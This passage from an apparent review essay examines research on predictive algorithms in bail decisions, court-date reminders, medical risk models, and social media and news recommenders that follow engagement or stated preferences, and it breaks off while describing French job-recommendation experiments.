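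The researchers trained an algorithm on the released defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, including any hearings they had missed before. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants it ranked in the top 1 per cent for risk of missing their next hearing, and 56.3 per cent of those released did miss it.

That alone doesn't prove that the judges made mistakes, because they may have disliked jailing people. Also, nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. If judges jailed every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the records didn't mention tattoos, the young defendants they released would look safe on paper. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that it is safe to release all young defendants.

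The researchers' first way round this problem is to compare lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both groups see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants the most lenient judges had released, and asked which of them the algorithm would have jailed to reach the stricter rate. This only moves people from release to jail, so it requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

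The algorithm would have chosen all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants. The stricter judges chose only a third of theirs from that group and the rest from across the whole range of risk. Their extra detentions cut missed hearings by 9.9 per cent. With the same number of extra detentions, the algorithm could have cut them by 20.1 per cent. Alternatively, it could have matched the judges' result while raising the jail rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

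In a bolder simulation, the algorithm re-ranked all defendants, so it released some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. Missed hearings fell by 24.7 per cent when the number of people in jail was held constant. Alternatively, the algorithm could keep missed hearings at the same level and cut the share of defendants jailed from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent, a drop of about 42 per cent. The final version of the paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), gives almost identical figures and adds that the algorithm could make such gains while reducing racial disparities.

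The assumption about jailed defendants is the weak point, so the researchers tried the alternative least favourable to the algorithm. They supposed that the most lenient judges had perfect insight, and that everyone those judges jailed would have missed a hearing. The estimated gains shrank a lot, to roughly 14 per cent fewer missed hearings or 19 per cent fewer people in jail. Because some gain remained, hidden information about the jailed defendants can't explain the whole result.

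The finding most relevant to motives came from a second algorithm, which predicted the judges' own decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues compared those decisions with a rule that released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. The algorithm used only the case file, while the judges also saw each defendant's face, clothes and manner. If those impressions had contained useful hints about what defendants meant to do, the judges should have done better than the rule, but they did much worse.

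*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses the general question of whether people who override an algorithm add valuable private information or bring back human biases and mistakes. In New York, judges' departures from their own usual pattern seem to have been mostly noise. But a bail hearing is a poor place to learn about a stranger's intentions, so the result is little guide to what a lawyer who had spent an hour with the defendant could add.

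Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law makes the decision depend on one prediction. They warn against treating sentencing the same way, because a judge may also care about deterrence, retribution and remorse. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge doesn't necessarily produce better sentences, because the data don't measure remorse.

### From old records to working courts

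The simulated gains assume that judges would always follow the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only pilots could measure the real effect, which might be smaller if judges override the algorithm badly or larger if they override it well.

Recommendations can also change judges' decisions for reasons other than the information they provide. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright thinks this is probably because judges can point to the recommendation if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. The New York bail study couldn't measure an effect like this because it assumed that judges would follow the algorithm. Its judges also already had a recommendation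 from a six-item checklist, so the study compares the algorithm with judges who had that help.

Old records are also limited because they describe how people behaved under old arrangements. If a court starts sending reminders or paying for transport, some people with bad records will start turning up, and a model trained on the earlier years will overestimate their risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing term for such forecasts, "zombie predictions". The bail study compares an algorithm with judges on the assumption that jail and release are the only options, but whether they should be depends on why people miss court.

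### Flight or forgetfulness

Lawyers call the risk of a missed hearing "flight risk", which makes missing one sound deliberate. In New York City in 2015, about 40 per cent of people given a court date for minor offences such as drinking in public or trespassing in a park didn't turn up. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, suspected that many of them had lost track of the date. The summons gave ample space to the defendant's height, weight and hair colour, put the court date near the bottom, and mentioned only on the back that missing it would lead to an arrest warrant.

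The city moved the date and place to the top of the form and put the warning on the front in bold. Police officers carried one pad of forms at a time and switched to the new form when they ran out or received new pads, so the researchers could compare the last people to get an officer's old form with the first to get the new one. Missed hearings fell by 6.2 percentage points from 47 per cent. This wasn't a randomised trial, but the two groups looked alike in their offences and past attendance.

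The next test was a randomised trial of 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Some got no messages, and the others got three texts in the week before their hearing.

| Messages | Reduction in missed hearings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Date, place and a prompt to make a plan | 6.0 |
| Date, place and a warning about arrest | 8.9 |
| A mixture of both | 9.9 |

Without messages, 37.9 per cent missed court. Averaged over the three versions, texts reduced that by 8 points, or about a fifth.

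The plan-making version is the most informative about motives, because a prompt to set an alarm probably wouldn't change the minds of people who had meant to stay at home, whereas a warning about arrest could frighten them into attending. Other evidence also suggests that people often miss hearings by mistake rather than by choice. In an online experiment, only 19 per cent of people who had looked at the old form could pick out the court date afterwards, against 38 per cent for the new one. And when New York stopped issuing warrants for many minor offences, missed hearings for those offences didn't rise significantly, as they should have if people had been weighing up the penalty.

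Still, about 30 per cent of those who received texts missed court. The trial shows that a text could prevent at least a fifth of absences. Those who missed court despite the text may include people who were avoiding the judge, couldn't get off work or never read the message, but the data don't separate these groups.

Fishbane and colleagues also found that ordinary people tend to get the motive wrong. For missed bills, medical appointments and similar lapses, 65 per cent of participants preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to stiffer penalties. For missed court dates, 43 per cent did, and participants were more likely to think the absence was deliberate. In another experiment, asking people to write down one reason someone might accidentally miss court raised support for the gentler measures from 63 to 82 per cent. Among criminal justice professionals, mostly prosecutors and defence lawyers,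 support was 89 per cent, although the sample may have been unusually keen on reform.

One point in favour of algorithms that ignore motives is that a bad theory of motive may do more damage than having none. For example, a court that confidently attributes missed hearings to contempt will punish people who forgot to attend.

Trials of text reminders have given mixed results. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier trials. Two, including the New York trial, found clear reductions, two found reductions that might have been chance, and one found slightly more warrants among people who got a text. The paper's own trial randomly assigned 5,709 clients of public defenders in Santa Clara County, California, some of whom faced serious charges. The share of clients issued a warrant at the first hearing fell from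 12.1 to 9.7 per cent, and the share jailed over a missed date fell from 6.6 to 5.2 per cent. The reminders cost about 60 cents per case.

The Santa Clara messages also asked clients to reply "YES" if they planned to attend, and about half did. Only 2.9 per cent of those who confirmed received a warrant at their first hearing, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who didn't. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not claim that replying made people attend, since organised people may be more likely to do both. Whether it did hardly matters for a forecast, because the answers to one question about people's intentions separated two groups whose risks differed almost sixfold. A court would still be wrong to treat silence as defiance, because some of the messages went to the wrong number.

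### Why one score can call for different responses

An example with invented numbers shows what a risk score leaves out. Three defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of missing their hearing if the court does nothing. The table gives each defendant's chance of missing the hearing, in per cent, under four responses by the court.

| Defendant | Nothing | Text reminder | Free lift | Jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
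| Tends to forget dates | 40 | 15 | 38 | 0 |
| Has no way to get to court | 40 | 38 | 12 | 0 |
| Is thinking of leaving the state | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The benefit of a response is the difference it makes:

benefit = risk without the response − risk with it

A jailed defendant cannot miss court, so the benefit of jail for attendance equals the risk score. Ranking defendants by risk therefore also ranks them by how much jail would improve their attendance, and knowing their motives would not change the order. This is why the bail study could ignore motives and treat bail as a forecasting problem, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance that a defendant will miss court despite a text reminder or a lift depends on the reason for the absence, which the risk score doesn't contain.

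The table also shows a problem with using the score to decide whom to jail. Jail would get all three defendants to court, but for the first two, a text reminder or a lift could achieve most of the same benefit. Liu and colleagues quote American guidance that conditions of release should be the least restrictive that reasonably assure attendance and public safety. A judge can't follow that guidance using a risk score alone.

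Cook County, Illinois, for a time used a table that recommended supervised release for defendants above certain risk levels. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates what people will do without supervision, not how much supervision would help them. Liu and colleagues used the county's data to estimate how much supervision reduced missed hearings. On average, it helped riskier people somewhat more, which partly supports the county's approach. But the estimated effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants, so people with the same score could benefit quite differently. The researchers consider these estimates too rough to base a policy on.

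"Supervised release" also varies a lot from place to place. In Cook County it meant electronic monitoring, and breaking the monitoring rules can be a new offence. A pilot in Queens, New York, used the same name for a programme that offered counsellors and social services. A high score could therefore get one person an ankle tag and another a social worker, and no one can tell from the score which would suit either person.

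The same problem affects unemployment benefits. Liu and colleagues discuss an American programme that predicted how long claimants would stay on benefits and required those with the longest forecasts to attend training and job-search services. The predictions improved on earlier models from other states, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The programme may therefore have sent some people to training that couldn't give them what they needed, and passed over others with short forecasts who would have found work even sooner with a little help.

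There are decent reasons for going by risk anyway. Many people think help should go first to whoever is worst off, even if someone else would benefit more. The effect of a service is also much harder to estimate than the risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the service.

Liu and colleagues describe a "sufficient action" as one that improves the outcome for everybody, regardless of their circumstances. Prediction is enough to decide who should get such an action. Reminders are so cheap and harmless that a court can send them to everyone with a phone, without predicting who will miss a hearing or knowing why. Knowing the reason for an absence becomes valuable when the remedy is scarce, like a social worker's time, or harmful, like a month in jail.

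### Accurate models with the wrong target

Critics of prediction often cite three medical cases alongside the court ones. In all three, a model did what its designers trained it to do but would still have served patients badly. Its failure to understand motives contributed little to the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the same score, however, the Black patients were sicker, because the health system had spent less on them for the same level of illness. The problem was that cost was a poor measure of illness. The designers could fix much of it by predicting a more direct measure, without knowing why any particular patient had used little care.

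Liu and colleagues also make the fair point that choosing cost was less naive than it looks. Hospitals keep detailed billing records to get paid, so a developer who needs data on millions of patients will find cost data long before finding a better measure.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records to help decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. It predicted that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than others. This pattern was real, but the model did not account for its cause. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk of death.

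The model had estimated patients' risk *with* the usual treatment, but the hospital needed their risk *without* it. Recognising the problem took doctors who knew why the asthma patients had done well. Knowing exactly what every patient wanted wouldn't have helped, and neither would more records from the same hospitals, which would have contained the same pattern.

The knee study comes closest to the inversion problem. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained their X-ray reader to predict how much pain patients reported, rather than the clinicians' grades that are usually used. It found signs of knee problems that the standard grades missed, especially for Black and lower-income patients, whose pain the grades had left largely unexplained. Kleinberg et al. blame clinicians' implicit biases, but the grading scale may also be partly at fault, because even a fair radiologist will miss painful features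 that the scale omits.

This was also a measurement problem, because the usual training data recorded the clinician's opinion instead of the patient's experience. Pain is a mental state that no X-ray measures directly. The researchers asked people where it hurt and how much, then used a machine to find the physical pattern. This is a good example of non-behavioural data improving a prediction without a theory of motives.

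### When finding people doesn't help them

A model can predict the right outcome and still change very little. In 2012 Wisconsin introduced a system that predicts which pupils are at risk of dropping out of school. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, note that the state meant it to tackle deep racial gaps in achievement. An evaluation by Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores sorted pupils accurately by risk, but Liu and colleagues summarise the evidence on how the system affected pupils as "weak or null effects".

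A teacher may well know that a pupil is at risk of dropping out before seeing a score. The score doesn't explain why the pupil is at risk or provide help such as a tutor. Perdomo and colleagues argued that the state could target help about as well using only information about pupils' schools and districts. If so, the main differences in risk are between those places, and even a perfect understanding of one pupil's motives would do less than improving the pupil's school.

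Georgia State University had more success. In a six-year randomised trial, its programme of data-guided academic advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, according to Liu and colleagues. The obvious difference is that the university gave its data to advisers whose job was to act on it, though one American university and a whole state's schools differ in too many ways to compare directly.

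Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask how an agency should divide its money between better predictions and more staff. In their model, an employment office wants to find the 20% of jobseekers who will fare worst, but has time to see only some of those registered. They assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves. The results below come from putting example numbers into their formula.

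| Share of jobseekers the office can see | Share of variation in outcomes that the predictor explains | Share of the worst-off fifth it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 20% | 45% | 54% |
| 40% | 25% | 69% |

Of every 100 people it is looking for, the office finds 10 or 11 more with a much better predictor and 25 more by doubling the number of appointments. It should therefore hire more caseworkers unless that costs more than about 2.4 times as much as the better predictor.

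A proof covering a fairly wide range of conditions shows that better prediction is the stronger investment mainly when the existing predictor explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Systems now in use typically explain about 20 per cent. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern, even though the data don't follow bell curves.

The model counts a jobseeker as a success once the office has identified them, so it assumes that the help offered works. It also leaves out one advantage of the extra appointments, which is that caseworkers can ask jobseekers in person why they are still out of work.

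## Experiments on feeds that follow behaviour or stated wishes

Researchers can ask people who use a feed about things their behaviour doesn't show, much as a caseworker can ask a jobseeker about things the records leave out. They take posts that a recommender has ranked, ask users how much they want to see each one, and look for where the answers and the ranking disagree. Some researchers have also built feeds that follow stated preferences, which are the preferences people report when asked. Whether such feeds serve people better depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

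### Friends' posts on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, ran the Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. cite in support of the inversion problem. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both papers. The researchers asked 662 Facebook users in the United States to share their screens over Zoom. Users looked at the first 60 items in their news feeds and rated every post by a person, not a company, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An interviewer recorded each post's position and the poster's apparent race. The researchers didn't tell users that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 users they later asked had guessed.

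Users didn't rate posts by people of their own race more highly, but Facebook placed those posts 1.19 positions higher than other posts the user wanted equally. Of own-race posts, 19.2 per cent appeared in the first ten positions, compared with 16.9 per cent of the rest. The difference is small for any one post, but it recurs whenever someone opens the app, and users often read only the first few posts. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims instead, the gap among 200 users was 1.11 positions.

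They also examined Facebook's friend suggestions for 436 of the American users and found no sign that these favoured people of the user's own race. The estimate for India was also close to zero, but with so few users they couldn't rule out a gap of 0.84 positions. To support their view that the news feed had learned from automatic reactions, they surveyed another 300 people. On all nine measures, these people described their decisions about friend suggestions as more deliberate than their reactions to posts.

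The difference in deliberation was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much scores vary). The comparison is also flawed because the interviewers asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. So the audit shows that the news feed departs from users' stated wishes, but it can't show that the friend suggestions follow them.

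Users may have exaggerated their interest in posts by people of another race to avoid looking prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that the same politeness should have distorted the results for friend suggestions. The flaw also weakens this reply, because users have little reason to exaggerate how familiar a suggested friend is. Their better reply is that users didn't know race was at issue and would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts to make the averages equal.

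The evidence that users' own actions favour their group is weaker. Agan and colleagues recorded the last ten posts that each of about 100 users had liked or commented on, and people of the user's own race had written 59.9 per cent of them. Only 44.7 per cent of the posts that users rated most highly came from their own group, so the researchers conclude that behaviour was more biased than preference. However, own-race posts made up 60 per cent of all the posts by people in the audit's main data, so these users may have reacted to the posts they were shown without favouring their own group.

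### Choosing films in a hurry

To test the effect of haste directly, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and a gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film. They told some participants they had five minutes and showed them a clock that counted milliseconds. They told the others they had 15 minutes.

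Unhurried participants chose films recommended by someone of their own race or gender about 1 percentage point more often than other films. For hurried participants, the difference was about 3 points. The researchers then trained one recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about 1 position higher than the rest, and the one trained on hurried choices ranked them 2.7 positions higher.

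A second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't replicate the finding about people. The men's preference for their own group was 0.8 points when they weren't rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. But the recommenders trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 1.9 and 3.3 positions.

A ranking can magnify a tiny difference because it keeps only the order. Suppose people choose 10.1 per cent of the films recommended by their own group and 10 per cent of the others. Nobody watching them would notice a preference, but a recommender that sorts otherwise identical films by predicted choice will put every own-group film on top, even if the 0.1-point difference is a chance result of the sampling. An employer who works down a ranked list of applicants could similarly turn a barely measurable bias among past recruiters into a consistent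 one.

In a third experiment, white men in a hurry saw the films in random order or in an order set by a biased recommender. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points with the random order and 4.3 points with the recommender's, since people tend to choose from the top of a list.

The groups in the first experiment differed only in time pressure, so it shows that hurry can increase this bias, but the effect on people appeared in only one of two attempts. Hurry also isn't quite the same as automatic behaviour, because someone short of time might deliberately use a name as a shortcut. Automatic behaviour is a reasonable guess at the cause of the news feed's bias, but the Facebook audit didn't randomise anything, so it is much better evidence that the bias exists than of its cause.

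### Three timelines on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of each user's timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed, to form a chronological timeline. Users saw all the tweets in shuffled order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Many users took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines.

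| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Anger the reader felt, from 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Happiness the reader felt, from 0 to 4 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Wish to see such tweets, from −1 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same, for political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The engagement timeline left readers both angrier and happier, and with a worse opinion of the other political side. Across all tweets, users wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more than those in the chronological timeline. This counts in favour of behavioural inference, because the chronological timeline drew on accounts that users had chosen to follow. The algorithm did worse on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, but a company looking only at that total would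 have missed the worse result for political tweets.

Factors other than users' behaviour also shaped the engagement timeline. Elon Musk's tweets appeared in it 1,387 times, nearly five times as often as those of the next most frequent account. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the same tweets, about twenty per user. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted to see less like it. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Nobody scrolled through this timeline, so the results describe which tweets it would have contained and how users had felt about them.

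The timeline that followed stated preferences contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and its tweets made readers happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines, and readers felt no better about their opponents. The stated-preference timeline may therefore have exposed people to more content that confirmed what they already believed.

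This conflicts with the Facebook audit, where following stated preferences would have reduced the favouritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on reflection, but that favouring their own race in a feed is more often automatic. If so, asking people what they want won't remove a bias they endorse. But social pressure could produce the same contrast, since people are probably more willing to admit disliking political opponents than to admit disliking people of another race.

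Many tweets in the third timeline were tied because users had only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers saw no more of their own side than before. Users had given the tied tweets the same rating, so by their own account the change left them no worse off.

The test also put stated preferences at a disadvantage, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them. A working feed has far more candidates, which may well include civil posts by opponents that a user would be glad to read.

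### When a slow action is a poor guide

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the study of X users' values described earlier. The researchers ranked 19 values, such as tradition and caring, by their importance to each user. They compared that ranking with the values expressed in posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

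The correlation was 0.30 for posts by accounts the user followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts. People had followed accounts that broadly suited them, and the ranking partly undid that choice.

The researchers also looked at which actions matched users' values. Reposts matched best, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, followed by likes, at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies barely matched at all, at −0.07 and 0.06. Writing a reply takes longer than liking a post, but people sometimes reply in order to argue, which complicates the proposal that platforms should trust slow, effortful actions over quick ones.

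Epstein and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arises partly because people reply to posts they object to, and X's 2023 code weighted replies heavily. But replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the actions, which would be about 65 of the 961 they analysed, and they acknowledge that the explanation still needs a causal test.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

The Facebook and Twitter audits compare posts but don't test what would happen if a recommender aimed at something other than engagement from the start. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles. They asked 898 people how much they would *actually* want to read each of a set of articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, then trained one model to predict the first answer and another to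 predict the second.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants saw 42 posts about articles and indicated whether they would read each article now or save it for later. They then received an article either recommended by one of the models or chosen at random. The table compares the two models for the 2,504 people for whom they picked different articles. All scores are on a seven-point scale.

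| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal model tended to recommend articles such as personal finance tips, and the actual model articles such as a story about a paternity scandal. People given the ideal model's recommendation were less likely to choose it and enjoyed it less than people given the actual model's, but they felt they had gained more from it and were willing to pay more for the service. Both models did better than random choice on every measure, so even a recommender based on what people actually want to read does them some good by their own account.

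Both models used a new participant's reactions to 42 posts and differed only in what they had learned to predict. The model trained on other people's reported ideals could estimate the new participant's ideals from those reactions alone. The reactions were survey answers rather than clicks logged in daily life, but the result is still good evidence that behavioural data can serve people's reflective aims when a system is trained to predict the right target.

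The benefits are less certain than they appear in the table. Readers were asked whether an article made them better off, which is very close to the question used to train the ideal model. An article about pensions may make readers feel virtuous briefly, and nobody checked whether they went on to save more.

The 40 per cent also matters because most participants offered the ideal article turned it down, even though they knew they would then have to read one of ten articles picked at random. Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article anyway, to compare reactions fairly. On a real platform, most of these people would have chosen something else, as the Netflix subscriber did with *Lawrence of Arabia*, and the benefit would have depended on what they read instead.

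The ideal model isn't obviously the better choice either. Enjoyment is a benefit, and a person who reads celebrity gossip after a long shift may not want a feed that tries to improve them. The formal account of impulsive choice treats people's reflective preferences as their real ones, but these participants valued both kinds of article in different ways.

### What people can report about themselves

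In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young Americans to explain why their clicks and wishes differ. Each participant spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and reacted to whatever caught their eye. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone had engaged with a low-quality news source but gave that kind of source no more than one coin.

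The 20 interviewees, aged 19 to 24, tended to blame the platforms. They thought algorithms push controversial posts because anger brings clicks, which make money, and that a few very active users drown out everyone else. One had liked a conspiracy post and then received many more.

They may well be right about real platforms, but their explanation doesn't account for the gap in the study. The researchers, rather than a personalised algorithm, picked the eight posts in the mock feed, and participants still engaged with the low-quality ones. People often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory. In a demonstration that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Self-reports are therefore better evidence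 of what people approve of than of what made them click.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a participant who gave a source one coin may have felt neutral about it. Kim and colleagues left out the four people who showed no gap, so the interviews can't establish how common the experience is.

During the interviews, participants built an ideal feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative or an activist. They favoured reliable sources, and mixed left-wing and right-wing posts about as evenly as a feed sorted by popularity did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But the Twitter users, who were rating tweets for themselves, rejected those from the other political side. Perhaps people choose more balanced feeds for others than for themselves.

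Four participants built something close to an engagement feed. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational posts but didn't know which sources to trust, so following their choices would have given them the opposite of what they asked for.

Even people who know the subject well may leave out half of what they want when they describe a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some participants, asking what the feed was for and raising awkward cases, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light-hearted jokes. The others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone.

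After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from their new description and 29 per cent preferred the old one. Participants who had worked alone split almost evenly. Popowski and colleagues call people's difficulty in describing what they want an "articulation gap". Because of it, a platform that took people's first answers literally would serve them badly even if temptation played no part. The model offered suggestions and examples during the interview, so it may have introduced some of the wishes it recorded, but more participants still preferred the resulting posts.

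Stated preferences can be a poor measure because people may shade their answers to look good, endorse their own prejudices, misjudge which sources meet their standards or overlook things they care about. Clicks avoid some of these problems but have others. A disagreement between the two is a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that the clicks are wrong.

### Re-ranking feeds for six months

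Most of these studies lasted minutes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a far longer field experiment, which covered the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either the usual rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied when they used a desktop computer. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third added articles from credible news outlets.

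All five rankings followed researchers' ideas about what is good for public life, not the user's own stated wishes, so the experiment tests a third way of choosing a target.

With the five combined, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

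The effect on political feeling is small. It was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, and three of them changed. Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the last survey drew only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed. They expect a platform making the same change would have more influence, because the extension couldn't reach phones or alter what people choose to post. They may be right, but earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation when they removed reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources.

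The result for well-being is more relevant to whether a recommender serves its users. Six months of feeds designed to be constructive didn't make people measurably happier, and if anything they liked the platforms a little less. A feed can be better for society without being better for its readers. Use of the platforms barely changed, which is encouraging because it suggests that they could drop some divisive content without losing much of the engagement that brings in revenue.

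### Felt trust and earned trust

Humour seems like a good test of whether a recommender needs to understand people, since a friend knows what makes you laugh and a computer doesn't understand jokes. In *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah, Mullainathan and Kleinberg found that a computer predicted people's ratings of jokes more accurately than strangers, friends and family did. The human recommenders saw some of a person's ratings and predicted the others. The computer did the same by comparing those ratings with the ratings of many earlier participants, without any information about what the jokes meant.

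Participants still preferred to rely on a human, partly because they found a human's way of choosing easier to understand. When the researchers explained more fully how the computer made its choices, participants became more willing to use it, although the explanation did not make it more accurate.

This is strong evidence that a system can predict a reaction without understanding it. But the computer learned from people's ratings of how funny they found each joke, so it never had to infer amusement from clicks. A joke recommender trained on how long people looked at the screen might have learned to pick the longest jokes.

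The study also separates how much users trust a system from how much trust it has earned by serving them well. For jokes, people trusted the computer less than its performance justified.

Users of X made the opposite error. Epstein and colleagues asked them which values they thought the algorithm promoted, and compared the answers with the users' own values. The perceived match was slightly positive, at 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats, while the actual match was −0.04 and −0.23. By this measure, users overestimated how well their feeds matched their values.

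A sense of control can also raise felt trust. The interviewees in Kim and colleagues' study who were most satisfied with their news feeds believed that they controlled them, and one wrote "I and I alone curate my own feed". In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, felt trust and reported benefit rose together, but participants formed both impressions after a single article. A company could probably get the same ratings by recommending articles that looked worthwhile but that nobody needed.

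Experience can correct these errors when people find out quickly whether a recommendation was good. A listener knows within seconds whether a joke was funny. Someone who takes a job recommended by a website may need a year to judge it, and will never learn what the jobs further down the list would have been like.

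## Field experiments with job recommendations

A public employment service needs a way to compare recommenders without waiting a year to find out whether each recommendation led to a good job. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) developed one with France Travail, the French public employment service. They modelled what makes a vacancy worth showing to someone, ran two field experiments with nearly 50,000 job-seekers, and estimated how much people lose when a system recommends whatever they are likely to apply for. Few studies have tried to measure the inversion problem in a system that affects people's livelihoods.

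### What a vacancy is worth

In the model, a job-seeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply for each. Every vacancy has a utility *U*, which is how good the job would be for her, and a probability *p* that her application would succeed. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a vacancy with a small *p* must offer a better job to be worth the trouble:

surplus = U − (a + c/p)

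Here *c* is the combined cost of an application and a rejection, and *a* depends mainly on her prospects if she keeps looking. She also has tastes that no outsider can predict, such as a liking for a particular street, and the model treats these as random. She applies if the surplus plus this random part is above zero. Bied and colleagues show that the average gain to her from coming across the vacancy, after allowing for the costs and the risk of rejection, is:

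value = p × σ × log(1 + exp(surplus/σ))

σ stands for how much the unpredictable tastes vary. An application shows that a job seeker thought applying was worthwhile, but not how worthwhile, or how likely she is to get the job.

The table shows three vacancies with invented numbers. With σ set to 1, the formula simplifies to *p* × −log(1 − share who apply).

| Vacancy | Share who apply | Chance that an application succeeds | Hires per 10,000 people shown it | Value per 10,000 people shown it |
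|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.02 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 10% | 0.06 | 60 | 63 |
| C | 60% | 0.01 | 60 | 92 |

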